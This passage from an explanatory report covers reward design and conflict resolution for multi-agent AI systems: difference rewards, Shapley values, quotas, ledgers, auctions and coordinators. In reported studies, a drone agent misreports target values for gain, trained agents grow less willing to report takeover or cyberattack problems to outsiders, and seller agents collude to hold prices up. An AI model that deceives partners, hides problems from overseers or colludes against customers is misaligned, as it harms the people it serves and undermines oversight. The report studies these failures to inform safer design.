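Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, used a difference reward. In their two-agent teams, a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit depends on how much better the Solver does with the reasoning than without it. With the study's main training algorithm, the difference reward raised scores on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward in all four models tested.

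Other results were mixed. On a smaller mathematics test, AMC23, the difference reward raised one model's score from 25% to 35% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. With a second training algorithm, it lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. The method used extra computing to run the Solver alone, so the comparison slightly favours it. It also can't treat both agents the same way, because without the Solver there is no answer to score.

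Removing an agent can also distort the comparison, since the others then receive input they would never normally see. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, avoid this by replacing one message with another that the same agent could have written, then rerunning everything that follows. Ranking messages with four reruns each gave a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 reruns. Two 16-rerun rankings correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A model trained to predict the value of messages reached a correlation of 0.29.

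Teams trained with this method scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than teams trained with the stronger of two existing methods. But a rerun is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Developers can restart a conversation from any message, but they can't undo actions such as emailing a customer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that reruns also take more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reruns become unstable in large systems.

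A shared reward may work well enough despite being noisy. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. Every agent received the same credit for the organisation's result. During training, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. By contrast, Kimi K2.5's developers trained only the agent that directed the others, partly because they could not tell which agents deserved credit.

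Avalon-M1's agents were all copies of one model, so an improvement learnt from one agent's work reached all of them. A version that credited each agent separately might have learnt faster, but Zarov and colleagues did not train one.

### Choosing and measuring the objective

All these methods make agents pursue G more effectively, including any mistakes in G. Avalon-M1's agents almost always refused harmful actions, both before and after training. But in two of three test scenarios, involving an AI takeover and a cyberattack, they became less likely after training to report problems to people outside the organisation. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training never rewarded such reports, but they did not test that explanation.

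Even small differences in G can change what agents do. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, calculated when an agent should add an uncertain claim to its team's findings. Suppose the agents are searching a program for security flaws:

| How the team is scored | When reporting a possible flaw raises the expected score |
|---|---|
| Share of real flaws found | Always, if there is any chance that it is real |
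| F1, which balances flaws found against false alarms, currently 0.6 | If it is more than 30% likely to be real |
| One point per real flaw, minus three per false alarm | If it is more than 75% likely to be real |

A team that follows the top rule will overwhelm its users with false alarms, and perfectly aligned rewards would make it do so more reliably.

The designer also needs trustworthy information. A road operator can count cars and measure delays without asking drivers. A difference reward is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the agent. In the two-task example, an agent that duplicates A should earn nothing, but it earns 10 if it convinces the designer that its partner could not have finished A alone. The drone that lied about the value of its targets showed that language models sometimes misreport information when it benefits them.

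One defence is to limit the effect of false reports. In a second method that Li, Tian and colleagues tested, the agents rated themselves and each other, but the ratings could raise or lower an agent's reward by at most 0.2. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so no rating could make the reward for a wrong answer higher than for a correct one. This cap also limits how much honest ratings can help. Well-designed auctions go further by making honesty an agent's best strategy.

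### Agents with different owners

A company that owns every agent can rewrite their rewards, which need not be money. When the agents have separate owners, somebody has to pay them, and difference rewards rarely add up to G. If two agents duplicate a task worth 10, both earn nothing, because the task would still get done if either one were removed. If the task needs both agents, each earns 10, because removing either would lose the full value, and the rewards total 20.

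The Shapley value, which He and colleagues use to assign credit, avoids this problem. It averages an agent's contribution to G over every order in which the agents could have joined the group, and the agents' shares always sum to G. But it does not guarantee that an agent gains only when G rises. When both agents do task A, each one's Shapley value is 5, so neither will switch to B for 4.

*Towards Value-Constrained Credit Assignment in Fully Delegated AI Cooperatives* (2026) proposes dividing a cooperative's revenue according to how much each agent's contributions improve a shared model. Such payments could give owners a reason to join, but the owners would first have to agree on how to measure improvement.

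Owners may refuse a new reward that leaves them worse off. In the network with correct and defective software, switching to the defective version adds 3 milliseconds to the other user's delay. A charge worth 3 milliseconds would make the correct version the better choice for each user, whatever the other did. But a user who can install the defective version could also install one that never pays the charge. The charge works only if someone else, such as the operator of the routers between them, can collect it or block the traffic of users who don't pay.

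## Rules, ownership and coordinators

The operator of the routers between two network users doesn't have to charge the one who never slows down. It could simply refuse to carry more than a set amount of each user's traffic. A rule like this leaves the agents' goals alone and changes what they can do, so it works even if their owners would never accept a new reward. But somebody needs enough information to apply the rule and enough power to enforce it:

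| Method | Information needed | Power needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | How much each agent uses, and roughly how much it needs | Refuse requests over the limit | One agent runs out while another's share lies idle |
| Priorities | Whose work matters more | Make lower-ranked agents wait | Low-ranked agents never get a turn |
| One owner for each shared item | Who uses the item, and which version they have seen | Refuse everyone else's changes | Work stops when the owner is busy or offline |
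| Arbitration | Both sides' claims | Impose a ruling | Disputes arrive faster than rulings |
| Auctions | What each agent bids | Collect payment and withhold the resource | Bidders collude, or the richest always win |
| A coordinator | Every request and the state of every shared resource | Direct all the agents | Every agent is stuck when the coordinator is slow or wrong |

### A shared budget with no owner

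Suppose two agents share a budget of 10 and each wants to spend 6. Each sees that 10 is left and spends 6, so together they spend 12. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that agents that each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. Two kinds of rule can protect it. A ledger records everyone's spending in one place and rejects any request that would exceed the total. Quotas divide the budget in advance, so each agent has its own limit.

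Heng tested both on TeamBench, a set of tasks for teams of AI agents, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. A Planner wrote the plan, an Executor ran commands and a Verifier checked the result. The whole team was allowed 20 commands. Each arrangement had five runs:

| Arrangement | Commands used | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 57 to 72, median 70 | 5 of 5 |
| Team sees a live count | Median 29 | 4 of 5 |
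| Ledger refuses the 21st command | Exactly 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Quotas of 14 for the Executor and 6 for the Verifier | At most 20 | 0 of 5 |

The live count cut the median overspend from 50 commands to 9, which might be enough for a flexible budget. But four of the five teams still exceeded the limit of 20, and a second set of five runs with a live counter gave the same result. All the teams could see the count, but no agent was responsible for stopping at the limit.

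Enforcement ended the violations without reducing the work done. The ledger rejected between 1 and 32 extra commands per run, and its teams averaged 0.874 for partial progress, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams. Teams with quotas averaged 0.960, but the ledger teams also had to meet a stricter rule about the Verifier's approval, so the scores don't prove that quotas are better. All these results come from one model and one task.

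If the Executor needs 16 commands and the Verifier needs 3, the team's budget of 20 is enough, but the quotas would stop the Executor at 14. A ledger would allow all 19 commands but, unlike the quotas, would also let the Executor use all 20 and leave the Verifier with none.

An enforced limit controls only the quantity it counts. In 27 runs of an earlier version of the experiment, one team in nine passed, with or without a guard. The guard monitored an internal ledger that the task already kept within bounds. Meanwhile, the teams issued between 22 and 67 shell commands, and the scoring program allowed 20. Teams had also been given limits ranging from 15 to 30 in the task. Similarly, a company that caps the number of requests its agents make hasn't capped their cost if a single request can use a million tokens.

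### Priorities, owners and arbitrators

Priorities waste less capacity than quotas, because any capacity the top-ranked agent doesn't use goes to the next. But if urgent jobs arrive as fast as a server can process them, ordinary jobs never run. An operator can prevent this by raising a job's rank the longer it waits. Deciding the ranking is harder. In the merge-queue tests, agents often gave way to more valuable work, but only after a release manager had said whose work was more valuable.

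An owner is the one agent or program that may change a shared item, so all others must send it their changes. According to Heng, two agents can safely work at the same time without an owner if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. Some of Anthropic's coding agents met this condition by keeping to their own files, which meant they hardly worked together.

When one agent relies on another's work, the owner has to record what each agent has seen. Suppose a design agent lengthens a steel beam from 1 metre to 1.2 while a purchasing agent is ordering steel for the old length. The order is within budget and the purchasing agent has permission to place it, so a check of current permissions would approve it. The owner can catch the mistake only if its records show that the order was based on the earlier design.

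Heng tested this in a simulated phone company, where a fact about the customer's service changed after the agent had read it. A guard that checked only whether each action was currently allowed let the agent act on the old fact in all ten runs, while one that also compared versions prevented this in all ten. Heng introduced the changes deliberately, so the test doesn't measure how often agents act on old facts in practice.

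An arbitrator rules on each dispute as it arises, so it can consider facts that a fixed ranking leaves out. Janz and colleagues describe arbitration as dependable and transparent, but say that it doesn't scale to many agents with conflicting preferences. Arbitration also depends on what the parties report. The drone that misreported its targets would probably have misled an arbitrator as easily as it misled its partner. Some conflicts never reach an arbitrator because neither side knows that the other is causing its trouble.

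### Auctions and prices

If an arbitrator or a team lead ranks jobs by their stated importance, users have a reason to exaggerate. An auction makes exaggeration expensive. Suppose three agents want a processor's only free hour, which is worth 10 to the first, 7 to the second and 3 to the third. Each submits a secret bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is 7 if everyone bids honestly.

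Bidding its true value is an agent's best strategy here because its bid affects whether it wins, but not what it pays. If the first agent bids 12 instead of 10, the result changes only when a rival bids between 10 and 12, and the agent then pays more than the hour is worth to it. If it bids 8, it may lose to a rival that bids 9, even though winning at 9 would have left it better off by 1.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends this idea to several resources. Each winner pays the amount that the other bidders lose because of its presence, much as a congestion toll charges drivers for the delay they cause others. The auctioneer doesn't need to own the agents or see how they work.

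*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city's traffic-incident service that uses computers beside the city's street cameras and an AI model in a company's cloud. The city won't let raw footage leave its own systems, and neither party will give up control of its capacity. No coordinator can therefore allocate both parties' capacity, but the city and the company can still trade at a price.

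Auctions become harder when a job needs several resources. Suppose servers A and B each have room for one job:

| Job | Servers needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 |
| 2 | A and B | 8 |
| 3 | B | 5 |

If the auctioneer accepts the highest bids first, it takes job 2, which fills both servers, although jobs 1 and 3 are together worth 11. Bidding honestly is also no longer the best strategy. The owner of job 1 gets nothing by bidding its true value of 6, but if it bids 9, jobs 1 and 3 win. The other owners would have got a total value of 8 without job 1 and now get 5, so the owner of job 1 pays the difference, 3, for a job worth 6 to it.

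With three jobs, the auctioneer can compare every combination and choose the best, so honest bidding is again in each bidder's interest. With many jobs, the search can take too long. Lovén and colleagues proved that accepting the highest bids first is enough when the groups of services that depend on each resource are either separate or nested. In the example, jobs 1 and 2 depend on A and jobs 2 and 3 depend on B, so the groups overlap but neither contains the other.

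In the simulations, adding one such overlap made the simple method miss the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds under heavy load, but even the worst of 2,000 rounds still reached 95.3% of the best possible value. The effect on honesty was more serious, because an agent could gain by misreporting what its jobs were worth in all ten test runs.

Lovén and colleagues also tried a market that adjusts prices step by step instead of charging VCG payments. Even without an overlap, lying in this market was profitable in 4% of runs at full capacity and in 94% when capacity was a tenth as large.

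An intermediary can remove the overlap by managing the affected resources itself and selling simple packages. This restored the best allocation of whatever the intermediary offered, but the system accepted about 18 fewer jobs per round, out of 92. Posting fixed prices is simpler and doesn't depend on agents reporting honestly. Under heavy load, fixed prices did about as well as the adjusting market, provided somebody had set them at a suitable level beforehand.

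Even a well-designed auction has limits. If the second bidder for the processor hour agrees not to bid, the winner pays 3 instead of 7, and the two can share the saving. Bids also measure what owners can pay, so a charity's urgent job may lose to a rich company's trivial one. Janz and colleagues add that the proofs cover a single round of trading. When agents trade repeatedly and learn, the guarantees may fail, and the market's operator may start to act in its own interest.

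### What a coordinator costs

A coordinator that holds all the shared facts can find conflicts that no pair of agents can. Suppose three agents each control a switch. The first two switches must match, the second and third must match, and the first and third must differ. Any two of these demands can be met together, but not all three.

Heng found the same kind of conflict when agents matched terms across several databases. When each agent saw only one pair of databases, the combined matches contained contradictions in 9 of 40 tasks, and checking each pair separately found none of them. A single agent that saw everything left no contradictions. A program that checked the whole network caught all nine cases, but the agents then removed 47 matches to fix them, and average accuracy fell slightly.

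A coordinator's advantage comes from its information, so it has no advantage on facts that nobody reports. In another of Heng's tests, an agent had to name the current version of a setting from a log whose last entry was hidden. It was right in 12 to 17 of 40 tasks, about what guessing would achieve, whether it reasoned longer, worked with a reviewer or took a vote. It got all 40 right when given one extra sentence stating the answer. Putting a more capable model in charge won't help if the agents send it incomplete summaries.

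The cost of collecting all that information depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and computing budget for each. Across 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, the averages were:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Reasoning turns per task |
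|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Separate agents, answers combined at the end | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Agents that discuss the task as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Team under a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Coordinator plus discussion among the agents | 45.2% | 44.3 |

A team with a central coordinator needed 285% more turns than a single agent, and a team of equals needed 263% more. Central control therefore took only slightly more turns than discussion, but neither improved the average result much.

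The averages combine very different results across tasks. In financial analysis, a coordinated team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent because its members could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a crafting game where each step depends on the one before, the coordinated team scored 50.3% lower. One coordinator assigned an agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could see both at once.

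Kim and colleagues also report that errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams of separate agents and 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that errors caused. The final results differed much less, with separate agents failing 63% of tasks and coordinated teams failing 54%. The study used models from 2025. Each team worked on one shared task, so the study is better evidence about the overhead of coordination than about how well a coordinator settles conflicts between rival owners.

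Delay grows quickly as a coordinator gets busy. If it can handle ten requests a minute, the usual queueing formula gives an average of 12 seconds per request when five arrive each minute, and a minute when nine do. Waymo's cars had this problem during the San Francisco power cut, when too many requested confirmation at once. A backup coordinator protects against a breakdown, but if the two lose contact and both act as the one in charge, they may assign the same resource to different agents.

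A coordinator also puts privacy at risk. To choose between two companies' jobs, it may need to know their deadlines, budgets and customers, and anyone who breaks into it gets both companies' secrets. Janz and colleagues therefore recommend central control within each organisation, where the information already is, and lighter methods, such as negotiation or prices, between organisations.

A simple program can enforce many shared limits without a coordinator that can reason. Heng's teams already had a Planner when they exceeded their shared limit of 20 commands, but they had no program to count the commands and block any after the twentieth.

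### Matching the method to the conflict

Janz and colleagues set out a broader map in an Internet-Draft, a working document for the IETF, which develops Internet standards. It covers ten families of methods for settling conflicts between the AI agents that manage networks. Janz and colleagues published it in June 2026 as an individual draft, so it isn't an agreed standard. Simplified, their advice is:

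| Conflict | Example | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Demands that cannot both be met | One agent needs a link on while another needs it off | Refusal, priorities or arbitration |
| Aims that pull apart | More bandwidth at a lower cost | Weighted scores, negotiation or reasoned argument |
| A scarce resource | Several services need the same link | Quotas, priority queues or prices |
| Order of actions | Two agents update the same device | Taking turns, with priorities to decide who goes first |
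| Harmful side effects | Saving power in one cell weakens coverage in another | Trials in a simulation, and checks afterwards |
| A goal against a standing rule | A plan breaks a policy that an engineer set by hand | Let one take precedence, or restate the policy as a goal |

Much of the guidance on coordination comes from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications. According to Janz and colleagues, one ETSI specification lets a coordinator give automatic controllers different priorities, disable some of their actions or make them take turns. Another describes scoring each goal and choosing the plan with the highest weighted total, which requires somebody to choose the weights. An ETSI report on selling network services to customers describes using prices to allocate resources.

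The draft recommends combining methods. Fixed limits first rule out unsafe actions. A method suited to the conflict then selects one of the remaining plans, and the operator tests the chosen plan on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. If something still goes wrong in the real network, the system returns to its last working settings and alerts a person.

An example in the draft shows why the later steps matter. An operator gives more capacity to one high-priority service. Within a fraction of a second, the radio controller takes capacity from a neighbouring service. The routing controller needs seconds or minutes to adjust, but the admission program is already letting in more users. Until the routes change, the neighbouring service is too slow. Each controller is acting correctly, so checking their instructions individually would not reveal the problem. A digital twin could show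 it in advance, but only if it reproduces the controllers' different speeds.

The draft suggests arbitration, weighted scores, negotiation and fixed rules for a first version of the IETF's design for such agents, and leaves markets for later. It supports markets under the right conditions, but this support isn't independent of the auction study because Lovén is an author of both.

### Designed rules or evolving norms

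Li and colleagues doubt that anybody can write good enough rules in advance. Agents keep learning after release and meet situations that no designer foresaw. Li and colleagues would instead let agents develop norms through experience. A protocol might begin as a penalty for hoarding, which changes agent i's objective from u_i to

u_i − αH_i

where H_i measures how much the agent hoards and α sets the size of the penalty. The agents would then revise the protocol as they learnt how their actions affected others and what others expected of them. Self-driving cars, for example, might experiment with how closely to follow one another. Li and colleagues accept that this would involve mistakes, and suggest that a minor collision could teach a car where the boundaries are.

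The best argument for this approach is that written rules always leave gaps. Traffic law, for example, leaves gaps about braking, which human drivers fill with unwritten local habits. Rules also go out of date. In a simulation of 200 purchasing projects, Heng changed the rules two or three times per project. A checker that kept the original rules accepted 3,961 invalid actions. Another had the new rules but checked only the data the old rules required, and it blocked 2,618 valid actions.

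However, the same simulation shows that designed rules can adapt. A third checker worked out which data it needed each time the rules changed. It made neither kind of mistake, and it reported the cases that no available data could settle. This worked because somebody had stated the new rules, whereas an agent that learns a norm has to infer it from other agents' behaviour.

Designed rules can also guarantee from the start that certain failures won't happen, which learning can't do. If all agents claim resources in the same fixed order, they can't deadlock. Agents whose norms evolve may have to go through the failures those norms are supposed to prevent. Evolving norms can also blur responsibility, and Li and colleagues themselves ask who should answer for the harm if an agent has changed its own goals.

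Their account of stability is weaker than their criticism of fixed rules. They represent the protocol as a quantity P that moves towards an equilibrium P*:

dP/dt = −γ(P − P*)

If γ is positive and P* stays fixed, the gap shrinks steadily because of the equation's form. The equation doesn't show that learning agents would behave this way or that P* would be good for everyone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that protocols may never settle and that cooperation isn't guaranteed, and their two case studies are hypothetical. Anthropic's agents did invent a norm, the speed contest that settled their language dispute, though it may not have been neutral.

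The two sides differ less than they seem to, because both combine fixed rules with learning. Li and colleagues allow protocols to act as hard limits where safety is at stake, and they think agents need some fixed framework for revising their goals. Janz and colleagues include learning, but only in a supporting role when an operator has promised customers a certain level of service. Fixed rules make most sense where one mistake can do lasting harm, such as a minimum distance between cars. Agents can more safely learn habits such as who merges first, because a bad habit only causes delays.

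### When better communication leads to collusion

Communication helps agents share a budget or a road, but it can also help them cooperate against outsiders. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

Competition should keep prices low in such a market. If four sellers all charge 14 and split 100 customers equally, each earns 100. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 attracts all the customers and earns 399. The others have the same incentive, so the sellers keep undercutting one another until the price is close to 10.

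Anthropic's agents began colluding almost immediately when they had a private channel. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public list of their prices.

Repeated trading can explain why the sellers didn't need to talk. A seller that undercuts the others earns 399 once, but earns nothing afterwards if they respond by cutting their prices to 10. A seller that keeps its price at 14 earns 100 every round, or 400 after four rounds. Any price cut appears on the public list at once, so each seller can expect a quick response.

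Sellers with equal costs would charge the same price under full competition, so matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Anthropic considers the behaviour collusive but doesn't report how far the matched prices were above 10. Copies of one model might also choose the same price because they reason alike. If that price was high, customers would pay more whether the sellers colluded or only reasoned alike.

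Banning private messages is therefore not enough, and hiding the public prices would stop customers from comparing sellers. A coordinator could make matters worse. Li and colleagues describe a data platform that advises many owners of solar panels and batteries on what to charge for electricity. If it gives them all the same advice, they may raise prices together without an agreement. A regulator that looks only for agreements would miss this, so it would also need to compare prices with costs.
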